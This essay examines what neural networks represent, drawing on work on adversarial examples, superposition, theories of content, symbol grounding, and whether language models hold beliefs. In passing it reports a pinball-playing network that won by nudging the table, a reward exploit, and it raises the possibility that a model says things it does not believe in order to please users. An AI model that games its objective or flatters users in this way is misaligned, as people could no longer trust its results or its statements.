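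Training may not fully explain why people and networks rely on different features. In an experiment that Bowers and colleagues describe, people and networks learned new categories that they could recognise either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other features at all. Networks relied on the other features, even when earlier training had given them a preference for shape. But that earlier training was very different from a child's experience, so the experiment does not rule out that richer experience would change how networks learn these categories.

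### The remaining gaps in 2026

As of 2026, the gap between networks and people has narrowed most in the choice between shape and texture and in accuracy on distorted pictures, where some models are now more accurate than people. Error consistency has improved less. Blurring the pictures roughly halved the gap left by Imagen, but OpenCLIP still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

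Higher accuracy could make models less like people. Wolff and colleagues expect a model that outperforms people to use features that people do not. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) reports that the mismatch with human strategies was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. This need not conflict with the gains in shape choices and error consistency, because ViT-22B's results suggest that these tests do not all measure the same thing.

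Networks are still much more sensitive than people to tiny, deliberately chosen changes, as the 2026 attacks on vision-language models show. The metamer results are older and come mainly from image classifiers, so they do not establish how much the strongest models of 2026 differ from people in which pictures they treat as the same. Researchers would need access to those models' activations to measure this, because answers alone cannot show which pictures a model represents in the same way.

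## Deciding what a network represents when its features are not human ones

Suppose that an image classifier has an internal state, C, that leads to the label "cat". C depends partly on things people can see, such as ears and whiskers, and partly on a fine pattern of pixels that people cannot see but that tends to accompany cats in photographs. Someone now adds this pattern to a photograph of a dog. C occurs, and the network answers "cat". There are four possible verdicts:

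- C represents cats, and the network has misrepresented the dog.
- C represents the mixture of visible parts and fine pattern that predicted cats in training. The altered photograph contains enough of this mixture, so C is accurate and only the label is false.
- C's content is indeterminate, because nothing settles whether it is about cats or about the mixture.
- C represents nothing, although people can still treat it as evidence that a photograph shows a cat.

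### Where the standards disagree

Suppose that half of the photographs show cats, and that C occurs for 95% of those and 5% of the others. C then carries about 0.71 bits of information about whether there is a cat. The network computes C from the pixels, so some property of the pixels, perhaps a very complicated one, must be present exactly when C occurs. C carries a full bit of information about that property. If carrying any information about something is enough to represent it, C represents both cats and the pixel property, along with many other things. If C represents only what it correlates with best, it always represents the pixel property, and so can never be wrong about a photograph.

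*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophical book about the content of AI outputs, gives the example of StopSignDetector, a network that makes a light blink when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. The network may be detecting some property other than being a stop sign, which the book calls S. S may be too complicated for anyone to grasp, and two networks trained on the same photographs may detect different properties. An altered photograph is "misclassified" only if the network was detecting stop signs. If it was detecting S, its response to the altered photograph is evidence of what S is.

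Theories based on function differ on what C represents, as they do for the toad that snaps at a pellet. A theory like Millikan's implies that C is about cats, because tracking cats made the labels right. A theory like Neander's implies that C is about the mixture its units respond to. The training task also affects what a network represents. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory in Millikan's tradition to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an algorithm assigns to words. He concludes that the embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. The embedding for "cat" would then be accurate or inaccurate about how people use the word, not about the animals.

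The relations between a network's states are little help in deciding what a single state represents. If the distances between its states for cats, lynxes and trucks match how similar those things are, that would be some evidence that the states represent them. But photographs of similar animals probably have similar fine patterns too, so the distances could match the similarities between patterns about as well. We would have to find out which match explains the network's success.

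| Standard | What C represents | Whether C is wrong about the altered dog |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount of information | Cats, the mixture and much else | No clear answer |
| Best correlation | The pixel property that sets it off | No |
| Function, judged by what made the labels right | Cats | Yes |
| Function, judged by what the units respond to | The mixture | No |
| Structure | Whichever subject's relations explain the network's success | Depends on the subject |

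The standards disagree because a correlation depends on what activates C, while a function also depends on why training kept C. The two nearly always go together in ordinary photographs, but not in the altered dog.

One response is to accept the indeterminacy. Bergman argues in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that it may be a real feature of some representations, and compares it with vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald, but some men are plainly bald. Similarly, C could be wrong about some pictures even if nothing settles whether it is about cats or the mixture. If an alteration like Nakkiran's, which exploits a quirk of one classifier, caused C, the picture would contain neither a cat nor the mixture, so C would be wrong on both readings. Whether C is wrong remains uncertain only when the alteration adds patterns found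 in photographs of real cats, as many did in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments.

One could also give up on content and treat C only as evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire. *Making AI Intelligible* objects that StopSignDetector's light is good evidence only if S goes with stop signs in new photographs, and training shows only that it did in the old ones. This overstates the problem, since engineers routinely test classifiers on photographs left out of training. But those photographs usually come from similar sources, so success on them does not show that S goes with stop signs everywhere. The book also conjectures that a full theory of when such evidence is reliable would almost be a theory of content.

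### Artefacts

Researchers have tended to regard non-robust features either as noise or as real patterns in the data. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), Buckner proposes that some of them are artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. Examples include lens flares in photographs and the Doppler effect, which makes the horn of a passing train seem to drop in pitch. A naive listener may conclude that the horn has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to estimate the train's speed.

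Buckner's most detailed example is the Gibbs phenomenon, which appears when we build a signal with a sudden jump out of smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 at *x* = 0, the sum of the first *N* waves is

$$f_N(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

With five waves, the sum rises to about 1.18 just after the jump before settling near 1. With 125 waves, it still rises to about 1.18, but much closer to the jump. This overshoot reliably marks where the signal jumps, but its height is misleading. A doctor could use the overshoot in a heartbeat recording to distinguish the phases of each beat, but could make a serious mistake by using its height to set a pacemaker.

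A pattern that people cannot perceive may be real rather than an artefact. Many animals have four types of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, where most people have three, and can see real contrasts in a bird's feathers that are invisible to us. To tell a real pattern from an artefact, researchers need to know where it comes from. For example, they traced the faint checkerboards in early image generators' pictures to one operation in the network, and could then reduce them.

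One possible source of non-robust features is interference between concepts that share the same units, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose a network with two units represents "cat" by the direction (1, 0), "carpet" by (0.5, 0.87) and "wool" by (0.5, −0.87). Adding 0.4 of carpet and 0.4 of wool gives an activation of (0.4, 0). Measuring this activation along each direction gives 0.4 for cat but only 0.2 each for carpet and wool, even though cat was not part of the sum.

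*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that attacks can exploit this kind of interference. Correlations in the training data influence which directions overlap, which could explain why the same alteration fools several networks. Fragility may also have other causes. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that changing superposition in very small networks changed their robustness, and that adversarial training changed their superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training changed superposition, which is weaker evidence that superposition makes such classifiers fragile.

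If the fine pattern that sets off C is an artefact, that would explain how C can be both useful and misleading, but it would not settle what C represents. The naive listener hears the pitch that reaches the ear accurately but is wrong about the horn, and C might likewise be accurate about a pattern but wrong about a cat. Discovering where the pattern came from would not help the classifier unless engineers then changed the network or its inputs.

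### The riddle of induction

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a longer version of Buckner's argument, connects non-robust features with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds to be green after *t*, not blue. Goodman asked why we are justified in projecting "green" to new cases but not "grue".

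Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would also need a date to define "green", as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards", so the date in our definition of "grue" does not explain the difference. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits of classification. Quine replied that these habits come from evolution, which shaped our senses to notice properties that helped our ancestors survive.

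A classifier's training photographs raise a similar puzzle. The cats in them have both a visible shape and a fine pattern, and the photographs alone do not determine which the network should rely on in future. People rely on the shape, which Quine explains by our evolutionary history, but a network has no such history. Quine also thought that mature sciences would eventually stop relying on our natural sense of similarity. Buckner therefore takes seriously the possibility that some sciences will progress through patterns that people cannot grasp. On its first entry in a competition to predict how proteins fold, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such systems may rely on complex patterns spread along the whole protein chain.

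The fine pattern is better than grue in one respect, because it keeps predicting cats in new photographs as long as nobody tampers with them, whereas "all emeralds are grue" makes a different prediction from "all emeralds are green" for every emerald after *t*. The pattern can therefore be projected to untampered photographs but not to tampered ones. Grue is more like what Gabriel Goh calls a containment, which combines a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. We lose nothing by replacing a containment with its robust part.

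To separate artefacts from real patterns, Buckner recommends triangulation, which means asking the same question with several very different methods and trusting the answers they agree on. Li and colleagues did something similar when they compared four kinds of learning, and non-robust features did badly. But a pattern that only one method detects may still be real, just as a bird's feathers have extra colours that no number of ordinary human observers would find.

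### Proxies for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes states like C without crediting networks with concepts. A functional concept proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in a certain set, but fails to do so in at least one task outside that set. C would be a proxy for the concept of a cat if it played that concept's causal roles with ordinary photographs but not with altered ones.

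Some of the evidence that networks develop such proxies comes from an experiment on an image generator. When researchers switched off units associated with trees, the generator drew fewer trees. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that a person with the concept of a bed would not connect beds with smudges, and that the network had learned correlations between pixel patterns, without any content.

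Some proxies lead to success for the wrong reason. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, until an investigation revealed that it was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Similarly, a network that played a pinball video game scored better than people by nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over a valuable switch. On a real machine, this nudging would have ended the game.

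Conversely, in the Actually Smart Hans problem, a network might succeed because it has found a feature that holds in new cases but for which people have no concept. Boge describes a network called SciNet that learned to predict the movement of a pendulum. Of its three central units, one tracked the damping of the pendulum, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers could recognise these quantities by plotting the units' activations against them, because physicists already knew them. If a unit had tracked an unknown quantity, the researchers would not have known what to plot its activations against.

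Boge uses an analogy to reject the idea that adversarial examples might show that networks have alien concepts. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man who was wearing a little make-up, we would suspect that something was wrong with the officer, not that the officer had alien concepts. But the analogy assumes that the make-up only slightly changes the features the officer relies on. A change that looks tiny to a person can be several times larger than the normal variation in a fine pattern. A better comparison would be an officer who identified people by a faint scar, which make-up can hide completely.

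The idea of a proxy is useful because using it requires us to specify the tasks in which a state works like a concept. Boge's evidence is good reason to doubt that these networks had the concept of a bed or a panda, but it is weaker evidence that their states had no content. The units for trees carried information about trees, and changing them changed the picture as expected. Boge suggests that the only condition such states must satisfy is that training ends near a low value of the loss. This comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because how training proceeds does not settle what the resulting states do.

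### Whether fragile features rule out representation

If relying on non-robust features meant that a network represented nothing, many animals would represent nothing either. Baker and colleagues mention experiments in which frogs reacted to cardboard cutouts as they did to worms, although the cutouts resembled worms only in general shape and movement. These results may be a reason to think that the frog's state is about moving shapes rather than prey, but not that it is about nothing. Similarly, the horse Hans did not represent sums, but he must have perceived his trainer's cues to respond to them.

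People also respond to simple cues, as when they see a face in an electrical outlet, but nobody concludes from this that people cannot represent faces. Adversarial changes even slightly influence people's choices. The philosophical difference between people and frogs is that people can recover from such mistakes, whereas frogs, as Fodor writes in a passage quoted by Buckner, "have no way at all of telling flies from bee-bees".

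Fragile features also affect what a network does, so a state that depends on them can pass the test of use. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that VGG-16 units that seemed to detect particular objects also responded to adversarial pictures without those objects. This is a good reason to doubt the units' labels, but it doesn't show that the units represent nothing, since they could be misrepresenting the pictures or representing something narrower than their labels suggest.

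The more a state depends on patterns that can occur without cats, the less reason we have to think that it represents cats. If C responded only to the fine pattern, the only reason to think it represented cats would be that tracking the pattern had made the network's labels more accurate.

### Whether successful prediction is enough

For a similar reason, labelling cats well does not prove that a network represents them either. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) points out that non-robust networks predict very well, so a network's success does not guarantee that its states make sense in human terms. The pinball network succeeded without using the flippers, and Hans gave the right answers without doing any arithmetic.

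A formula can also predict well without representing what produces the results it predicts. In the nineteenth century, Johannes Rydberg found a formula that worked for the lines in the light given off by atoms, although he had none of the concepts Niels Bohr later used to explain them. A system's success shows that something about it fits the cases people have tested. Showing that C is about cats would require the network to succeed in cases where only the cat or only the fine pattern is present.

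### What would decide a particular case

An experimenter could use four kinds of picture: cats with the fine pattern, cats without it, the pattern without a cat, and neither. If removing the pattern hardly changed C, and C responded only weakly to the pattern alone, C would mainly be tracking what cats look like. The experimenter should measure C itself, because the label also depends on other states. The pictures should be as natural as possible because, as Baker and colleagues note about the frogs, an unnatural stimulus may trigger a different mechanism from the usual one. Training a new network on the altered pictures would then help show whether the pattern occurs in photographs of real cats.

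Landau and Keren stress that the content of a state depends partly on how later parts of the system use it, so the rest of the network provides further evidence of what a state represents. When a hand grasps at empty air, we suspect a misrepresentation because the movement would have been right if an object had been there. GoogLeNet provides little evidence of this kind because it only labels pictures. Qwen3-VL provides more, because it described an altered picture of a dog on stone steps as a tabby cat lying there. If one internal state produced the descriptions of the coat and posture and the answers to further questions, it would have the effects of a state about cats, which would be hard to explain if it were only about a pattern of pixels.

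Buckner (2022) proposes in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that a state is about whatever the system would get better at indicating as it learned from its own failed predictions. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty", her concept was, on this theory, already about cats, because she would learn from such mistakes. A frog that never learns to stop snapping at pellets has no state about flies in this sense, though it may have states with more modest content.

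An experiment with ravens shows how the test can work. Ravens hide food more carefully when another raven is watching, but sceptics suspected that they were only reacting to the direction of the other bird's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to spy on hidden food through a peephole. When the ravens later hid food near an open peephole, while recorded sounds of another raven played behind it, they behaved as if a rival could see them, although there was no gaze to react to. A network would pass a similar test if C began responding to new signs of cats and stopped depending on the fine pattern once that pattern became unreliable.

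This test cannot be applied to most image classifiers on their own, because their weights are fixed after training and people supply the right answers during training. Buckner excludes this kind of supervised learning because the person who supplies the labels already knows what the state is supposed to be about. His requirement is stricter than most theories of function, which let any kind of training give a state its content. Under those theories, if the training data included many cats without the fine pattern and the network learned to label them correctly, there would be a good case that C's function is to track cats.

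Sometimes none of this evidence exists. If cats and the pattern always occurred together in training, and C does nothing except produce a label, then whether we say C represents cats or the pattern depends on which theory of content we adopt. In that case, it is most reasonable to conclude that C's content is indeterminate. The same may be true of the state that led GoogLeNet to call a panda a gibbon.

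## Comparing grounding, use and belief in networks and people

GoogLeNet uses its states for little besides producing labels, whereas a language model can use information about pandas in answers, arguments and stories. But a model trained only on text has never received even a photograph of a panda, so it is unclear how any of its states could be about pandas.

### Whether text can connect a model to the world

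In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem by asking whether someone could learn Chinese from nothing but a dictionary written in Chinese. Looking up a word would lead only to more Chinese words, never to the things the words are about. Harnad argued that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. People can interpret its symbols, but the symbols have no meaning of their own.

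Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts replying itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never come across a coconut. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they imagine an octopus that nobody detects. Many people would still feel that its messages are not about coconuts and that the islanders supply all the meaning.

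Researchers use "grounding" for links from a word's representation to images and movements, to other words, to a database, or to what another speaker means. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that each of these links connects one representation to another, and so doesn't explain how the second one got its content. They think solving the grounding problem requires referential grounding, a link between a representation and the thing itself. Words such as "and" and "or" may be an exception, because their role in reasoning seems to be all there is to their meaning. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

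A common reply to Bender and Koller is that people refer to many things they know almost nothing about. In Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's theory, a name refers to someone through a chain of uses that leads back to when that person was named. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a language model's words can refer in the same way if the model counts as part of the community that uses them. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers drop this requirement because a person can pass on a name by repeating it involuntarily. New names are harder to explain. When a model names part of a picture it has just made from keyboard characters, that name has no earlier chain of uses.

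Even if a model's words refer to things, its activations may not represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. Whether those sentences have meaning is a separate question from what is in the reader's mind. The names in a telephone directory likewise refer to people, although the directory does not track them.

For the activations, Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a longer causal chain, in which pandas affect people, people write about pandas, and the text shapes the model's weights. Most of us know about enriched uranium only through such a chain, yet our thoughts are about uranium. However, someone who reads about uranium has usually learned words like "metal" and "heavy" partly from experience, and can understand uranium in terms of them. A model trained only on text has learned no words that way, which weakens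 the comparison. The example shows that some representations can get their content entirely from other people, but not that all can.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists infer things too small to see. They cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on symbols from processes with hidden states. Suppose that a machine is equally likely to be in state A or state B, and that it prints a 1 80% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B. After a single 1, the probability that the machine was in A is

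$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

In the experiment, the machines could also change state between symbols. The transformers received only the symbols, but the geometry of their activations matched the geometry of the correct probabilities, even where these formed an intricate fractal. Learning to predict symbols can therefore lead a network to track the process that produces them. This gives the octopus a better chance of learning about the process behind the messages, although a process involving coconuts and one involving something else could produce the same pattern of messages.

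### What training on human preferences adds

A causal chain does not explain how a state could be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière use function to explain this, and they find a suitable function in the later training that most chatbots receive. People rank several of the model's answers to one prompt, using norms such as truthfulness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and engineers adjust the language model towards answers that this network scores highly. If true answers score higher because they match the facts, the model acquires the function of producing answers that match the facts, and it fails to perform that function when it gives a false answer. The model can have this function even if it is usually wrong, just as a prey animal can have states whose function is to detect predators even if most of its detections are false alarms.

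A critic could say that the rankings select for answers that please people, which often happen to be true. Raters can also reward only what they believe, as Williams pointed out about capitals. Testing answers automatically during training, for example by running a program the model had written, would avoid this limit, but would connect the model only to the facts tested.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary function. In a 2022 experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with the numbers computers use to specify those colours, and it then produced suitable numbers for other colour words. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it could do this for blues when all the examples were reds. If the examples do give the model this function, a wrong number would misrepresent a colour for as long as the prompt lasted. But the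 model's weights do not change during a prompt, so the suggestion depends on whether picking up a pattern from examples counts as learning.

If a causal chain through text and the right kind of training are enough, a model needs neither a camera nor a body to represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that having senses would not be enough either. They imagine a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings from implants, which capture everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, but it would still be predicting recordings that other beings had made. Nothing in its training would give its states the function of tracking footballs rather than patterns in the recordings.

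They accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does. The example also depends on the training goal. If the same network controlled a robot and learned from its failures to kick real balls, there would be good reason to think its states were about balls. The senses and a body could then matter because they make this kind of training possible. When the final version of their paper appeared in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that models had become more multimodal and used tools more often. These changes alone do not solve the problem. GoogLeNet has always received pictures, and it is still unclear whether its states are about gibbons.

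### Thinking about absent things and planning

People can imagine a panda riding a bicycle or plan a trip to see a panda. Millière and Buckner mention researchers who reserve "representation" for states used in this kind of conscious, deliberate thought. This definition would exclude every state in a language model.

The object a language model represents is nearly always absent, so a more useful test is whether a state can become active before the text mentions its object. This happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended with that word. The model still needs a prompt to start, whereas people's thoughts can wander unprompted.

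The evidence on how well networks combine representations is mixed. Standard transformers put familiar words into familiar sentence structures almost perfectly, but they used to fail almost completely on new structures, such as "The cat on the mat saw the child" after training on sentences like "The child saw the cat on the mat". Millière and Buckner report later work that traced many of these failures to accidental patterns in the tests, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence. The networks improved significantly when researchers removed these patterns.

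To plan, a system must work out what would happen if it took different actions. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to play out future moves. But Millière and Buckner cite a 2024 study which found that a transformer trained on chess had learned to look several moves ahead. They also cite work that found similar mechanisms in language models playing text-based games.

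*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses a study by Williams that compared planned rhymes and similar states, which may be intentions, with human intentions. Like intentions, these states can concern something several words ahead and help to bring it about. But they seem to lack commitment. A model that had selected "hat" as its final rhyme often wrote a line that would also suit "cat", so the rejected word still had some influence. Friedman and Duede reply that people also choose plans that leave a fallback open. To decide between these readings, researchers could make the alternative slightly more attractive halfway through the line and see whether the model switches, since people who have formed an intention usually resist small temptations to reconsider.

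Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them solve problems that need more steps than one pass through the network allows. These written steps can be misleading evidence of planning. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and in which training on nonsensical steps sometimes improved performance. Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as file systems and web browsers, provide better evidence of planning. They break a goal into parts, write code, run tests, and revise the plan when the tests fail. The plan affects what the agent does next, and observers can check this.

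### Conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2024 for calling a model's internal state a belief. Accuracy requires such states to be mostly true. Coherence requires them to be consistent with each other, so a model should not treat both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. Uniformity requires that the same method for reading truth from the activations work for chemistry as well as geography. Use requires the model to rely on the state to produce its answers.

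The truth probes that failed on negated statements fell short of coherence and uniformity. Friedman and Duede think later results support accuracy and uniformity, at least in large models, but they describe the evidence on use as unclear. In May 2026, they found no consensus on whether language models have beliefs. They also point out that a truth probe may be detecting what experts widely believe, since the two nearly always coincide in the training statements.

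A state could pass all four tests without being a belief. Someone packing for a trip may assume it will rain and take a coat without believing it will. Philosophers call this acceptance. Beliefs depend on the evidence, while acceptance also changes with what is at stake. The traveller would stop assuming it will rain if the coat were very heavy. To tell belief from acceptance in a model, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately, which ordinary probing does not do.

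The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state that cannot change in response to strong evidence is not a belief. A model's weights are normally fixed once training ends, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the model can still adjust to new information within a conversation because its activations change. It may therefore have short-lived beliefs without lasting ones. A person who accepts a correction usually still accepts it the next day, while a corrected model may return to its old answer in the next conversation.

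It is also hard to measure how strongly a model believes something. Keeling and Street, whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, examined three methods: asking the model how confident it is, counting how often it repeats an answer, and looking at the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. The results of the first two depend partly on the random choices and settings used to generate text. The third measures confidence in a word rather than in a fact. A model asked for Australia's capital may give "Canberra" a low probability because it is about to begin its answer with "The capital is".

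### Whether models act stably enough

On most theories, a system has beliefs and desires only if they work together to produce action. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains what it does, whatever is inside it. Representationalists also require internal states with the right content and effects. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations, but that on either view the evidence for stable dispositions to act is inconclusive.

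Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the receiver, but GPT-4's offers did not change. Coding agents pursue much longer plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agents' behaviour reflects training, instructions and prompts that may conflict. The second complication does not apply to every agent, since engineers can add memory that carries over between sessions.

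They consider instability the most serious problem, because a slightly different prompt can lead to very different behaviour. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the one playing chess has no interest in the poetry another is writing. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all of the behaviour, with the model sometimes saying what it does not believe. The first reply does not help if a model contradicts itself within a conversation. The second needs independent evidence about what the model takes to please a user, since almost any answer could otherwise count as an attempt to please.

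Both replies could be tested, but the 2026 papers mostly call for experiments rather than report them. Goldstein and Levinstein propose checking whether a model's strategy in a game stays the same when the prompt changes. Friedman and Duede would also vary the training, the available tools and how much of the conversation the model can still use. A belief should persist through irrelevant changes of this kind but change in response to relevant evidence.

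Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we can argue that language models have minds without waiting for such results. Their argument, as Millière and Buckner explain it, starts from the everyday observation that language models answer questions. On their view, answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so our reasons for saying that a model answers questions are also reasons for saying that it has beliefs and intentions. The difficulty is in the first step, because an automated telephone line also answers questions about opening hours, and few people think it has beliefs. If the difference is that language models respond sensibly to a huge range of questions, then it matters whether they do so consistently, which is again the question of stability.

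Deflationists hold that it is always a mistake to attribute a mind to these models. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine one of their arguments, that models fail on small variations of tasks they seem to have mastered. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". Models correctly answered that the surgeon was the mother, but some gave the same answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died. People make comparable mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Failures can also have unrelated causes, as when models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters. These replies work for isolated failures, but widespread instability would be harder to explain in these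 ways.

The other deflationary argument is that a model only predicts tokens, so we don't need beliefs to explain what it does. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that one event can have explanations at several levels. For example, we can explain a person's action by their reasons and also by their neurons. "It predicts tokens" is true of every possible output, so it does not help us predict which answer a model will give. They defend the modest position that models may have lean beliefs, which are states with the right content and effects but without the feelings and self-awareness that accompany many human beliefs. Lean belief has requirements that are easier to meet, but it still has to guide behaviour in the way beliefs do.

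### Belief, desire and harm

Goldstein and Levinstein care about these questions partly because, on one influential view, to harm something is to frustrate its desires. Belief matters here because desires lead to action only when combined with beliefs about how to satisfy them. Representation alone is not enough for desire. Othello-GPT represents which discs are on the board, but nothing suggests that it wants any disc to be there.

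Millière and Buckner describe Patrick Butlin's view that some systems built on language models are agents because they learn to choose actions that serve a goal. In his view, to have desires in a fuller sense, they would also have to reason with their goals and learn a coherent set of them, whereas designers specify the goals of most current agents.

Goldstein and Levinstein add that being open to harm may require consciousness as well as desires. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. A model's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence of whether it is conscious because, as Grzankowski and colleagues note, it learned from text in which people describe their feelings.
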